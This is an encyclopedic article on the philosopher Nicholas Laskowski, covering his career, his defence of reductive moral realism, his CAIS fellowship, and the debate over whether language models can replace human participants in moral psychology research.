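# Nicholas Laskowski: career, metaethics and work on AI safety

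## Who is Nicholas Laskowski, and what posts has he held?

Nicholas Laskowski, who publishes as N. G. Laskowski, is a philosopher at the University of Maryland, College Park. His main field is metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true, and what would make them true. In 2026 he became an associate professor with tenure (a permanent post), as the university announced that June in *Nick Laskowski tenured* (2026).

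People who follow AI might know Laskowski from his 2023 fellowship at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, or from two publications. One is an article, written with three co-authors, against replacing human research participants with language models, the systems behind chatbots. The other is a chapter arguing that conversational AI should be honest and not only truthful. According to his CAIS profile, *Nicholas Laskowski*, he also plans to study what engineers take for granted about morality when they try to give AI models a conscience.

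Laskowski's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026), dated January, lists 24 publications, three of them forthcoming at the time. Only these two pieces are about AI. Most of the others concern moral facts and the concepts people use to think about them, and a smaller group deals with gender, sexual orientation and honesty.

### What metaethics asks

Suppose Ana has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, and then someone offers her a concert ticket for the same afternoon. Whether she ought to keep her promise is a question in normative ethics, which is about which acts are right. If Ana's sister tells her "you ought to help", a metaethicist asks whether the sister has stated a fact, as she would if she said that the van seats three, or has only voiced disapproval of people who let their friends down. If it is a fact, the metaethicist also asks what sort of fact it is and how anyone could find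 it out. Two people can agree that Ana should help and still disagree about these metaethical questions.

The word "normative" applies to anything that concerns what ought to be done, what is good, or what there is reason to do. Advice to save for old age is therefore normative, even if nobody considers it a moral matter. Metaethicists often ask their questions about the normative as a whole rather than morality alone, and Laskowski usually does.

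Some philosophers deny that there are any moral facts. Expressivists think moral claims express attitudes, while error theorists think they try to state facts but always fail, because moral properties do not exist. Realists think that some moral claims are true and that facts make them true. Laskowski disagrees mostly with other realists. The abstract of his 2024 chapter "The Stuff That Matters", on his page at PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, uses the idea of a list of everything that exists to explain what divides them. Realists agree that moral items belong on the list, but they disagree about whether those items are like the others, which science and experience suggest are all natural and secular.

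Reductive realism is the view that moral facts exist and are natural facts, the kind that science and experience reveal. On this view, the wrongness of Ana's staying away might be a fact about the harm and disappointment it would cause, described in moral terms, much as being water is being H2O. Non-naturalism is the view that moral facts exist but are of a different kind from natural facts. A non-naturalist can agree that staying away would be wrong because of the friend's disappointment, but holds that the wrongness itself is a further fact, which a complete description of the psychology and sociology of the case would leave out. David Enoch, a non-naturalist whom Laskowski quotes in *Resisting Reductive Realism* (2020), holds that normative facts are "just too different from natural ones" to be included among them.

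The 2020 chapter also defines reductivism more exactly, as the view that normative things figure in a full account of reality but never at its most fundamental level. Naturalists add that only natural things figure at that level. Reductive naturalism is therefore one kind of reductive realism, and the most prominent. A theory that reduced goodness to whatever God commands would be reductive but not naturalist. Laskowski usually illustrates reductive theories with a naturalist one, the thesis that for an action to be good is for it to maximise pleasure.

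Not every naturalist is a reductionist. *Ethical Reductionism* (2018), an article defending the view that moral properties are identical to scientific ones, contrasts that view with the position of many of the so-called Cornell Realists. They hold that moral properties supervene on scientific ones, which means that two situations could not differ morally without also differing in some way that a science could describe, but they deny that the properties are identical.

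### Training and dissertation

Laskowski earned a BA in philosophy and history at Rutgers University (2003–08) and a PhD in philosophy at the University of Southern California (2010–17). Laskowski's earlier *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists Mark Schroeder as chair of his dissertation committee and Stephen Finlay, Janet Levin and Ralph Wedgwood as the other members.

Schroeder and Finlay are relevant to Laskowski's later writing. Laskowski describes Schroeder as a friend of reductivism. Finlay had worked out a detailed reductive theory, on which to call something good is to say that it raises the probability of some end the speaker has in view. For example, a hammer is good for hanging a picture because using it makes a hung picture more likely. Laskowski's first article, published in 2014 while he was still a student, was about Finlay's theory. He argued that a reductive naturalist would need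 several further assumptions to draw conclusions about reality from Finlay's account of the word "good". Laskowski and Finlay later co-wrote a handbook chapter on conceptual analysis in metaethics.

Laskowski's 2024 CV gives the title of his dissertation as "Resisting Reductive Realism in Ethics", but the philosophy department that awarded the degree lists it as "Rethinking reductive realism in ethics" in USC Dornsife's *Dissertations* (2023), as does PhilPeople. The department's version should be the correct one. The title in the CV may be a slip, since he published a chapter called "Resisting Reductive Realism" in 2020.

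That chapter opens with a scene from his student years. The director of graduate studies asked what his dissertation was about. Laskowski answered that some philosophers try to explain goodness, reasons and the like using only what natural and social scientists appeal to, and that a recently influential class of objections to them fails in instructive ways. The director asked whether he meant to defend reductivism about all normativity, and Laskowski said he did. The director said, "That's crazy", and wished him luck. Laskowski tells the story because he kept meeting the same reaction among ethicists, and explaining it became a large part of his work.

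### Posts since the doctorate

From 2017 to 2019 Laskowski was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany. He and Neil Roughley, the professor of philosophical anthropology and ethics there, started a workshop series called MetaEssen. The first meeting, on 19 January 2018, was on conceptual engineering in metaethics, the deliberate redesign of concepts rather than the analysis of existing ones. The two speakers were Knut Olav Skarsaune of Oslo and Matti Eklund of Uppsala. Participants read both papers beforehand so that the day could be spent on discussion, according to the PhilEvents notice, *Essen Metaethics Workshop (MetaEssen)*. The series continued after Laskowski left Essen, and Roughley's university page, *Neil Roughley*, lists six other colleagues who have helped him run it.

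In July 2018 Laskowski also organised a one-day meeting in Essen with metaethicists from Wuhan. The programme, in PhilEvents' *First Essen-Wuhan Metaethics Workshop*, lists him as presenting "The World is Not Enough" with Nathan Robert Howard, then at the University of Southern California. The paper, which discusses an objection that the British philosopher Derek Parfit raised to reductive realism, later appeared in the journal *Noûs*. Howard is his most frequent collaborator and co-wrote five of the 24 publications. Since 2018 Laskowski has also edited the "Moral Concepts" category at PhilPapers, the online index of philosophical writing.

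He moved to California State University, Long Beach, in 2019 and was an assistant professor there until 2023. Much of his teaching was introductory, including a course on the meaning of life that drew up to 120 students at a time. The course closest to his research was a graduate seminar in autumn 2020 on normativity and consciousness. His dissertation had also connected these subjects, borrowing from debates in the philosophy of mind, where many people find it hard to believe that conscious experience could be a physical process. He chaired four master's theses at Long Beach and directed the university's Applied Ethics Forum from 2019 to 2022. He held his CAIS fellowship from January to June 2023, during his last months in the post. Laskowski reports that he was also recommended that spring for early promotion to associate professor with tenure.

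He went to Maryland instead in 2023, again as an assistant professor. The department had advertised one post in ethical theory, starting in August 2023, in a PhilJobs listing titled *Assistant Professor*. The field and start date fit his move, though the listing doesn't show who was hired.

In autumn 2024, Laskowski taught a graduate seminar, "Naturalism, Non-naturalism, and Normativity", to about ten students. It covered the dispute at the centre of his own research. In the same term he founded a Normative Philosophy Seminar in the department. He has also helped to organise two workshops at Maryland. The fifth Northeast Normativity Workshop, on 7 and 8 June 2024, covered reasons, consent, love, bias and error theory, according to the University of Maryland's *Nick co-organizes workshop at UMD* (2024). The second workshop, Moral Metaphysics at Maryland, which he co-founded, took place in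 2025.

The promotion came three years after his arrival. The department congratulated him on 12 June 2026, and the University of Maryland's list of that year's promotions includes him with the entry "Tenure Awarded". The June announcement supersedes several older pages that still list him as an assistant professor, including the CAIS profile and an undated directory entry, the University of Maryland's *Nick Laskowski*.

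### Affiliations, and the place of AI in his profile

In January 2026 Laskowski listed three current affiliations outside Maryland, all dating from 2023. Two relate to AI.

Laskowski is also a research affiliate of Normativity, Gender, and Mathematics, a project at Tampere University in Finland that relates to his work on gender concepts. The Kone Foundation funds the project, which has helped to organise a workshop on normativity and gender (PhilEvents, *Normativity and Gender Workshop*).

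His CV also lists him as a research affiliate of the Machine Intelligence and Normative Theory Lab (MINT Lab) at the Australian National University. The philosopher Seth Lazar founded the lab, which combines philosophy with computational research on AI. One of its questions is whether an AI system can recognise the practical reasons that bear on its actions and act on them. The CV entry appears to be out of date. An earlier list of the lab's people, with an entry for him dated 24 July 2024, included him as an affiliate, but the lab's current site, where the latest news is from April 2026, lists him among the alumni. The lab moved to Johns Hopkins University in January 2025. He is best described as a former affiliate, because the lab is the better authority on its own membership and its current list is more recent than the CV.

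His third affiliation is with CAIS, as a research associate. The only evidence for that title is his own CVs of April 2024 and January 2026. His profile on the CAIS website describes his research and his post at Maryland but doesn't mention a position at the center. Nothing contradicts the title, but there is no evidence for it after January 2026.

Laskowski treats AI as a secondary area when he describes his own expertise. Academic philosophers commonly distinguish an area of specialisation, in which they do research, from an area of competence, in which they could teach a course. In April 2024 Laskowski gave moral philosophy, "esp. Metaethics", as his specialisation. He listed "AI Ethics & Safety" under competence, as part of applied ethics and alongside social philosophy. His PhilPeople page does not include AI among his areas, although it does include anarchism and the philosophy of consciousness.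 None of the courses on his 2026 CV has AI in its title.

MINT Lab's older profile, *Nick Laskowski*, written while he was an affiliate, also describes him as working "primarily in Moral and Social Philosophy" before it turns to AI. It mentions two newer interests, the idea of an artificial moral conscience and whether responsibility attaches differently to deciding to create an artificial being than to deciding to have a child.

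In December 2023, Laskowski presented his work on honesty in AI at a seminar at the Australian National University. He presented it again in February 2024 at the American Philosophical Association's Central Division meeting in New Orleans. In March 2024, at the association's Pacific Division meeting, he commented on Pamela Robinson's paper "The Hard Problem of Value Alignment". Value alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions.

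## What does he argue in metaethics?

Most of Laskowski's work in metaethics defends reductive realism, and much of it responds to one objection, that moral properties are just too different from natural ones to be identical with them. Enoch's wording of the objection has become a slogan, but many others share it. Michael Huemer calls value properties "radically different" from natural properties, and Parfit thought normative and natural facts were as unlike as propositions and chairs.

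*The sense of incredibility in ethics* (Laskowski 2017, in print 2019) takes its title from his term for the reaction behind these remarks. He finds it far harder to believe that being wrong is the same as failing to maximise pleasure than that alcohol is a compound of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. This is puzzling if reductive realism is true, and non-naturalists have the simple explanation that it is false. Laskowski accepts that the incredulity is real and looks for its source in the concepts people use when they think about morality. This was already the plan of his dissertation.

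People might balk at the sample claim because it is a bad moral theory. Schroeder had similarly suggested that philosophers resist reductivism because nobody has shown them a plausible reduction. In his 2020 chapter, Laskowski cites Enoch's response, which allowed that there might be reductions nobody has thought of yet but suggested that they would fare no better, because irreducibility may be one of the things people want a moral theory to preserve. Laskowski concludes that the incredulity comes before the arguments. He calls this evidence circumstantial, and it is thin, since it rests largely on what one opponent wrote. Better evidence is that Laskowski and David Copp, another prominent reductivist, both report the same difficulty, which can hardly come from having been persuaded that reductivism is false.

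### Pain, wrongness and the concepts behind them

Philosophers of mind are familiar with a similar reaction. Suppose a doctor tells Ana that the pain in her knee just is a certain pattern of activity in her brain. She may accept that the brain activity causes the pain and still find it hard to believe that the two are the same thing. Colin McGinn writes that consciousness appears to be "just a different kind of thing from activity in the brain".

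Some philosophers who think pain is a brain process say it seems to be something else because of how our concept of pain works. On the version that David Papineau and Katalin Balog defend, the concept picks out a state of the body, and using it also calls up an experience, or something close to one. Thinking about neurons doesn't. The two thoughts are so different that we take them to be about two things, although they could be about one. In 2013 Richard Yetter Chappell and Helen Yetter-Chappell suggested that reductivists in ethics could use the same strategy, but they left open what is special about moral concepts. Laskowski tries to answer that question. He thinks moral concepts call up desires, rather than sensations as the concept of pain might.

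Laskowski draws on hybrid theories of moral language, many of which are modelled on slurs. Someone who uses an ethnic slur expresses a belief about a person's origins and contempt for people with those origins. On a hybrid theory, someone who says "stealing is wrong" similarly expresses both a belief that stealing has some natural property and a desire not to do things that have it. Laskowski extends this account from words to thoughts and the concepts that make them up. On the simplest version, to use the concept WRONG is to think of an act as failing to maximise pleasure while desiring not to do whatever fails to maximise pleasure. He uses pleasure only as a placeholder for whichever natural property turns out to be the right one.

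This simple version fails for a reason Schroeder had already found in earlier hybrid theories. Suppose Stan believes that eating meat is wrong. On this view, he already has the desire. If he then works out that stealing fails to maximise pleasure, he has both the desire and the belief that the view requires, so he automatically counts as believing that stealing is wrong. But people can accept that an act fails to maximise pleasure and still wonder whether it is wrong, or infer that it is. Copp pointed out the same problem in reverse. If Stan believes that stealing is wrong, he already believes that it fails to maximise pleasure, so he can't infer the second belief from the first.

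Laskowski's solution is to replace the theoretical concept with a simple one, GNORW ("wrong" spelled backwards). GNORW picks out the same property as FAILS TO MAXIMISE PLEASURE, but it can't be analysed into parts, and people can acquire it without a moral theory, perhaps by encountering acts that have the property and learning to recognise others like them. On this view, believing that stealing is wrong means believing that it is gnorw and desiring not to do whatever is gnorw. He calls the view Laskowski's Unanalyzable Normative Concept Hybridism, or LUNCH. It allows Stan to believe that stealing fails to maximise pleasure without yet thinking of it as gnorw, so he can still ask whether it is wrong.

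He can use this view to explain the incredulity. When Ana considers whether wrongness is failing to maximise pleasure, her concept of wrongness activates a desire and her concept of failing to maximise pleasure doesn't. Both concepts pick out the same property, but using one is so different from using the other that she gets the impression there must be two properties.

Laskowski supports this explanation mainly by arguing that its rivals predict incredulity where there is none. Parfit and Enoch stress that normative thoughts matter to a person who is deciding what to do in a way other thoughts don't. For example, someone in a burning hotel needs to know that she ought to jump. But thoughts about oneself also have a special role in decisions, and Laskowski has no trouble believing that he is the brown-haired person typing. Ralph Wedgwood suggested that normative concepts seem different because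 nobody can define them in natural terms. But the concept of water probably has no definition in terms of H2O either, and chemists don't struggle to believe that water is H2O.

The 2020 chapter adds a third rival explanation, drawn from Finlay's theory that "good" always means good for some end. On that theory, philosophers might be baffled because they can't tell which end is meant. Laskowski answers that they would still find the reduction incredible even if someone said explicitly that it covered every end.

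### Objections to the hybrid view

His theory might also predict too much. If it applied to slurs, racists should find it hard to believe that the people they insult are simply people of a certain nationality. Laskowski admits the case is "tricky", and says it is difficult to know what racists find hard to believe. Another worry is that desires may have no conscious feel, and then it isn't clear how they could make one thought seem different from another. He replies that a desire might bring other experiences with it, and in 2020 he adds that it might change what a person attends to.

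Views like this one imply that everybody who understands "wrong" must share a desire, which has worried both Schroeder and Caleb Perl. Someone who knows that cruelty is wrong and doesn't care seems to be a counterexample. Laskowski thinks the implication is tolerable if the desire is something as common as wanting to get along with others in one's society, though he grants that a full defence would take more space. He also points to work by Ryan Hay in which the attitude is towards a general type of action, so someone can have it and still feel no motivation in a particular case.

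Andreas Mogensen has criticised Michael Ridge, another hybrid theorist, for relying on unanalysable concepts, and Laskowski recognises that the criticism may apply to him too. He answers that such concepts are ordinary, since a person can think "that dog" without being able to define the dog. He also sees nothing suspicious in having to invent the word "gnorw", since he worried about missing out on events before he knew the word "fomo".

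Laskowski raises a further difficulty himself. If moral concepts have no definitional links to natural ones, it should be easy to imagine a world with exactly the same physical, psychological and social history as ours in which slavery was not wrong. Most people find that very hard. Alison Hills and Anandi Hattiangadi say this is because such thoughts are contaminating or disgusting. Laskowski replies that he finds it just as hard to imagine a world naturally identical to ours in which everyone with dark hair must turn a cartwheel on the third Sunday of the month, even though that thought isn't disgusting. He suggests that imagining slavery with all its natural features already involves thinking of it as gnorw, which is most of what it takes to think of it as wrong.

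Morality differs from pain in this respect. Many philosophers readily imagine "zombies", creatures physically identical to people but with no experiences. Laskowski uses this contrast to argue against Neil Mehta, who thinks that something like unanalysable concepts can explain resistance to reduction in both fields.

This part of the theory is hard to reconcile with the answer to Schroeder, which requires Stan to be able to think of stealing as failing to maximise pleasure without thinking of it as gnorw. If he can do that for one act, it isn't obvious why someone couldn't do it for a whole world imagined in the vocabulary of science. Laskowski could say that imagining a world in full means using every natural concept one has, including GNORW, but he would need to explain why people can't leave that one out.

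If the explanation succeeds, it removes one reason for thinking reductive realism false, but it doesn't show that the view is true, and Laskowski doesn't say that it does. In "Epistemic Modesty in Ethics" (2018), he argues that philosophers should be modest about how far people can carry out the project of ethical theory, and that this modesty should change how they understand reductive realism. This connects fairly directly with GNORW. The natural property that wrongness turns out to be is probably more complicated than failing to maximise pleasure, so a reductivist shouldn't expect ordinary people, or even philosophers, to have a description of it ready.

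### Parfit's Normativity Objection

Parfit went further than the complaint about difference and claimed that anyone who has normative concepts can know from those concepts alone that reductive realism is impossible. The ordinary concept of heat left several answers open, so scientists had to discover that heat is molecular energy, but the concept always ruled out heat being a shade of blue. Parfit thought that the concept of a normative fact rules out natural facts in the same way, though less obviously. Laskowski (2015), in *Non-Analytical Naturalism and the Nature of Normative Thought*, had already replied to him on behalf of naturalists who don't rely on definitions.

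Other philosophers mostly dismissed Parfit's Normativity Objection. Copp agreed that rightness couldn't be a rocket, but saw no reason to think the concept of rightness also rules out serious proposals, such as his own theory that rightness is conformity to standards that help societies meet their needs. A journal referee called Parfit's arguments against reductivism "frankly amateurish". In *The World is Not Enough*, Howard and Laskowski (2021) think Parfit deserved a more careful reading, and they rebuild the objection as a dilemma.

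They argue against reductivists who think moral words work like "water". G. E. Moore observed that for any natural property, one can sensibly ask whether a thing that has it is good. He inferred that goodness is not a natural property. These reductivists reply with Saul Kripke's theory of words such as "water". On this theory, the word's meaning is just the substance it refers to, and past contact with samples fixed which substance that is. People who don't know any chemistry can sensibly ask whether H2O is water, even though it is. Perhaps people can likewise sensibly ask whether pleasure is good, even if goodness is just pleasure.

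If "rightness" works exactly like this, nobody can know without investigation what it refers to, or even that rightness is not a yellow rose. Similarly, someone who hasn't been told what Bill is can't say whether "Bill is not a yellow rose" is true, because Bill might be a rose that somebody has named. But people do know that rightness is not a yellow rose, just by understanding the words. Howard and Laskowski find this so plausible that they treat its denial as a reductio.

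A reductivist can avoid this problem by adding a description to the word's meaning, for example that rightness belongs to types of action, since a rose isn't a type of action. But people know other things in the same way. They know that the day being Monday is no part of why the true moral principle is true, just as they know it is no part of why seven is prime.

To explain this knowledge, Howard and Laskowski use a distinction from Kit Fine. "Either Socrates exists or he doesn't" is true in every possible world because in each world the facts about Socrates make one half of it true. "Socrates is identical to himself" is true regardless of what the facts are in any world. Howard and Laskowski argue that moral principles are like the sentence about self-identity, and that this is part of what they mean. Science, however, studies facts about what is where and when. On their view, a naturalist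 who reduces moral principles to such facts gives them a meaning they don't have.

The paper doesn't conclude that reductive realism is false. Howard and Laskowski find the objection "forceful" and then list five ways to resist it:

- deny that anyone knows such truths without investigation;
- accept that people know them without investigation, but deny that the knowledge comes from the meanings of words;
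- accept this knowledge in the case of the rose but not in the case of Monday;
- reject Fine's distinction;
- reduce morality to a wider class of facts than those about what is where and when.

They warn that reductivists who take the last route may end up with a view hard to distinguish from non-naturalism. Their argument also assumes a close link between what makes a sentence true and what it means, which they say they lack the space to defend, so rejecting Fine's distinction or its use here may be easier than they suggest.

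Howard and Laskowski count themselves among the "friends of reductivism", and acknowledge in a note that Laskowski's view in *The sense of incredibility in ethics* is broadly similar to the one that the yellow rose example threatens. So he has helped to raise a problem for his own theory. GNORW gets its reference from contact with acts that have a certain property, but that contact alone doesn't explain how people know that wrongness isn't a flower.

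### Against authoritative normativity

Chess and morality both have rules, but breaking a moral rule seems to matter in a way that breaking a rule of chess doesn't. Many metaethicists mark this difference by saying that morality, or some other standard, has authoritative normativity. McPherson and Plunkett (2024) explain in *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity* that this kind of normativity, if it exists, would settle what people "really and truly" should do.

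Howard and Laskowski (2025), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, argue that metaethicists can do without the idea of authoritative normativity. They begin with a case of Tristram McPherson's in which morality requires a person to stay and help, prudence favors taking the money and running, and she wants to know what to do. Howard and Laskowski prefer to think of moral and prudential reasons as two subsets of all the reasons there are. The person should weigh all her reasons together, and the result is what she ought to do all things considered. On the alternative view, morality and prudence are separate standpoints, each with its own way of weighing reasons, so she needs a further, authoritative standpoint to settle the conflict.

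One objection is that this puts etiquette on a level with morality, since reasons of etiquette count too. Howard and Laskowski answer that etiquette has a little weight and morality usually has a great deal, much as a cent and a dollar are both money but differ in value. Some people insist that the two are too different to share a scale, and to them Howard and Laskowski apply Laskowski's earlier diagnosis. The feeling of difference arguably reflects how people think of morality and etiquette more than what they are.

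Howard and Laskowski also have to deal with rival standards that take everything into account. McPherson and Plunkett imagine rules for a treehouse that depend on all the facts, including the moral ones, but have no authority over anyone. Howard and Laskowski reply that someone who is weighing moral reasons is no longer thinking only about treehouse rules, and that it is absurd to suppose these rules depend on all the facts, such as whether an unsolved conjecture about infinite sets is true. This doesn't seem to solve the problem, because a club could adopt the rule of doing the opposite of whatever the balance of reasons favours. Their more general reply, that such a rule gives a false answer to the question of what to do, covers that case.

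McPherson argues separately that a person needs an authoritative concept to choose between morality and prudence without being arbitrary. Howard and Laskowski describe a virtuous person who wants each thing in proportion to the reasons for it. She can choose by working out how to get what she most wants, without thinking about what she "ought" to do.

They also offer their own arguments against the concept. Drunk driving is serious, they argue, because it kills people, and calling that an authoritative reason adds nothing to the explanation. They compare those who look for authority beyond the reasons to Gilbert Ryle's tourist, who has seen all the Oxford colleges and asks where the university is. Their most provocative argument is that the concept is immoral, because it implies that good people ultimately care about what is authoritative, when they should care about things like pain and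 promises. This argument assumes that a perfect person's motives mirror the structure of normativity, an assumption that defenders of authority can reject.

The argument from simplicity is better, but it leaves the two sides closer than the chapter's subtitle, "No Gods, No Masters, No Authoritative Normativity", suggests. Howard and Laskowski agree that one "ought" settles what to do, but deny that it needs a special property to settle it.

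### Ought simpliciter

What a person ought to do simpliciter is what she ought to do full stop, not merely according to morality or prudence. Morally, for example, she ought to give to charity, and prudentially she ought to invest. In *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, Derek Baker denies that there is an ought simpliciter worth believing in. He thinks we should reject the question of which she really ought to do, because the only coherent notion of an ought simpliciter comes with "preposterous" commitments about how people should act.

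Laskowski opposes scepticism about the ought simpliciter in "Skepticism About Ought Simpliciter Skepticism", an article for the journal *Inquiry*. He has also argued against authoritative normativity, and at first sight the two positions seem to conflict. Baker mentions the authoritative ought, the ought simpliciter and the all-things-considered ought together, as names philosophers have used for whatever is supposed to resolve conflicts between standards. If these are all the same thing, Laskowski can't reject the authoritative ought and keep the ought simpliciter.

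The two positions are consistent if ought simpliciter is the ought that reflects the balance of all reasons. In their chapter, Laskowski and Howard defend that ought and cite Baker for the worry about etiquette. They answer that reasons of etiquette count, but usually for very little, which is also a way to avoid preposterous advice. The positions would conflict only if an ought simpliciter had to have some authority beyond the reasons that support it. Holding both positions does commit Laskowski to the claim that all reasons can be weighed on one scale, so a sceptic who thinks that moral and prudential reasons have no common measure will reject both.

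### Gender and sexual orientation

Laskowski has also written about social categories. In "Moral Constraints on Gender Concepts" (2020), he criticises a theory on which context determines whether words such as "woman" refer to biological or social features, and suggests instead that these words have several related meanings. "Categorical Phenomenalism about Sexual Orientation" (2023), written with T. R. Whitlow, explains sexual orientation in terms of conscious experience and opposes the common view that it is a disposition to behave or desire in certain ways. In "Gender Unrealism" (*Ergo*, 2026), he and Howard set out a position on gender that they call unrealism.

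## How did he come to AI safety, and what did the fellowship lead to?

Laskowski started working on AI during his six months in San Francisco as a CAIS Philosophy Fellow in 2023. His CVs list no earlier publication or talk on AI. He doesn't seem to have said publicly why he applied, and his profiles at CAIS and MINT Lab describe his projects without giving a reason for them.

He had already spoken about honesty, a topic that would carry over to AI. In June 2022 he and Howard gave a talk called "Honesty, Conscience, and the Self" at Wake Forest University. Laskowski also lists talks on honesty at Pepperdine that November and at UC Davis in February 2023, soon after the fellowship began. His work on honesty in AI probably grew out of these talks. His other project at CAIS, on the use of language models in psychology, has no equally clear precedent in his earlier work.

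### The CAIS Philosophy Fellowship

*Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered philosophy PhD students and postdocs $60,000 and a housing stipend to work on conceptual problems in AI safety from January to August 2023. The organisers explained in comments that the programme was full-time and that fellows would have to do any unrelated research in their free time. Laskowski, an assistant professor, was more senior than most of the people they had in mind. He received $71,664, and the housing stipend may account for the extra $11,664.

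According to *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the Center for AI Safety recruited philosophers because AI safety is a young field and much of its conceptual groundwork is still missing. Fellows were to find an unclear idea in the field's literature, analyse it, and publish the result for technical researchers and decision-makers to use. One such idea is corrigibility, roughly whether an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off.

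A $1,433,000 grant recommended by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy funded the fellowship. It also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with deliberately misleading inputs) and for competition prizes at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The fellowship therefore cost less than the full sum, but there is no public breakdown. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* dates the award to February 2023, when the fellows had already started.

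The fellows heard guest lectures from philosophers, including Peter Railton and Hilary Greaves, and from AI researchers, including Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. By CAIS's count, they produced eighteen papers. They also ran workshops and set up a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*. Many of the papers were about the dangers of advanced AI. Elliott Thornley wrote about the problem of designing systems that people can shut down, and Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that AI agents built on language models reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. William D'Alessandro co-wrote a paper on language models and biological risks, according to MINT Lab's *William D'Alessandro*.

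Laskowski's own topics had less to do with catastrophic risk. MINT Lab describes one project on the roles that language models can and should play in psychological research, which led to an article with D'Alessandro, Jacqueline Harding and Robert Long. It describes another on whether models benefit people safely when their designers make them truthful, honest or trustworthy, which became his chapter "Honest AI".

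### Language models as research participants

The article is a reply to psychologists and computer scientists who had compared a language model's moral judgements with people's. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) 464 short scenarios from five earlier studies, such as somebody stealing a parking space or saving a person from being hit by a car. The model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. But people, unlike GPT-3.5, condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and GPT-3.5 judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

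In *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2023), Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues call such correlations "impressive" but deny that they support "any interesting degree of replacement". The three-page article, which appeared in a column for opinion pieces in the journal *AI & Society*, makes four replies.

Dillion and colleagues had proposed that language models could help researchers develop hypotheses, pilot questions and check results they already had from people. Harding and colleagues reply that these uses only supplement human participants. Developing a hypothesis doesn't involve participants, and checking results against a model requires results from people. Researchers pilot questions to find out whether people will misread them, and language models are too good at processing text to show this.

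This reply is correct, but the two sides largely agree, since Dillion and colleagues had written that models would probably "never fully replace" human participants. Harding and colleagues are mainly answering the question in the title of Dillion and colleagues' paper and some hints in its text.

The point about piloting has also become weaker. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that models could track people's reports of how confusing a set of scenarios was. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated participants to improve the design of experiments before people take part in them. However, researchers often need to know how people will misread a question, which is harder to predict than whether it will confuse them.

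### Surprising answers

The second reply is the most important. If a model makes a surprising judgement about a scenario that nobody has tried on people, the researcher might have discovered something about human morality. But the model might also have responded to an irrelevant detail, or the scenario might be too unlike its training data. Harding and colleagues argue that the only way to find out is to ask people, in which case the model hasn't replaced human participants.

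In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues later showed how a model can go wrong in this way. They greatly altered the meaning of 30 scenarios from the 2023 study by changing a few words or even a single letter. People's ratings changed, but GPT-4's often barely did. The table gives three examples, rated from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral).

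| Original and reworded scenario | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator door on an elderly neighbour / an elderly mosquito | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself / food for one's children | 2.56 / −0.32 | 3.70 / 3.81 |

Dillion and colleagues (2026) object that many of the reworded scenarios make little sense, and they mention the one about the mosquito. The objection is fair for that scenario, but the ones about shaving an elder and neglecting one's children make sense.

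Dillion and colleagues' own new evidence is stronger. They wrote 72 new scenarios that were unlikely to be in the models' training data, and asked 727 Americans to rate these and 72 of the old ones. Four models' ratings had correlations with people's ratings of 0.89 to 0.95 on the new scenarios, only slightly below the 0.97 to 0.98 on the old ones, so the models were not simply repeating memorised ratings. But the new scenarios weren't designed to look like the old ones while meaning something very different, so the weakness that Schröder and colleagues found may remain.

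Researchers also can't tell from a high correlation which of a model's answers are wrong. If models could reliably identify their own mistakes, researchers would need to consult people only about the doubtful cases, and the second reply would be much weaker. Dillion and colleagues tested this in 2026 and found that models estimated their own error poorly but predicted fairly well how much people would disagree with each other.

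The models did less well on questions about family and gender roles from a 32-country survey published after their training data ended. GPT-4.1's predictions of national averages had a correlation of 0.60 with the real ones, and those of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, 0.50. When Llama predicted individuals' answers from details such as age, sex and religion, the correlation was 0.28. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the moral scenarios, because the models and the type of question were different, but they are far too low for a model to replace a survey.

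*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports a more favourable result. But the results of the survey it used came out in early 2024, and three of the four models had training data from after that date. The paper acknowledges that the models may have seen the results and includes tests for memorised answers.

### Weak evidence and experimental data

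In 2023, Dillion and colleagues recommended that researchers let a model's answers change their beliefs only slightly. Harding and colleagues do not object to this. They say that if GPT-4 classifies controlled forest burns as morally good, that is some reason to expect that people would agree. But their third reply is that many things provide weak evidence without counting as experimental data. A taxi driver's opinion about an election is some evidence of how people will vote, but it isn't polling data.

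Later work on statistics supports this distinction. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to reproduce human experiments with models. In two large collections of experiments, effects in models correlated with those in people at roughly 0.5 and 0.85, but the models exaggerated the size of the effects. Depending on the model, they also produced statistically significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people, so a psychologist who relied on them would publish many false findings.

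Researchers can turn a model's answers into proper data by putting the same questions to a group of people and to the model, measuring how the answers differ, and using the difference to correct an estimate based on many more answers from the model. Jessica Hullman explains in *Validating language models as study participants* that this avoids the bias that comes from using the model alone. The benefit so far is modest, equivalent to adding at most about 15% more participants. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* also recommends using models as simulation tools and checking their output against human data.

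### Changing moral opinion

Finally, Harding and colleagues argue that psychologists will always need to work with people, however accurate a future GPT becomes. They say a model gives a snapshot of average moral opinion over some past period, while people's moral views keep changing, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s. *The Personality Trap* (2026) lists the same problem under the name "value lock-in".

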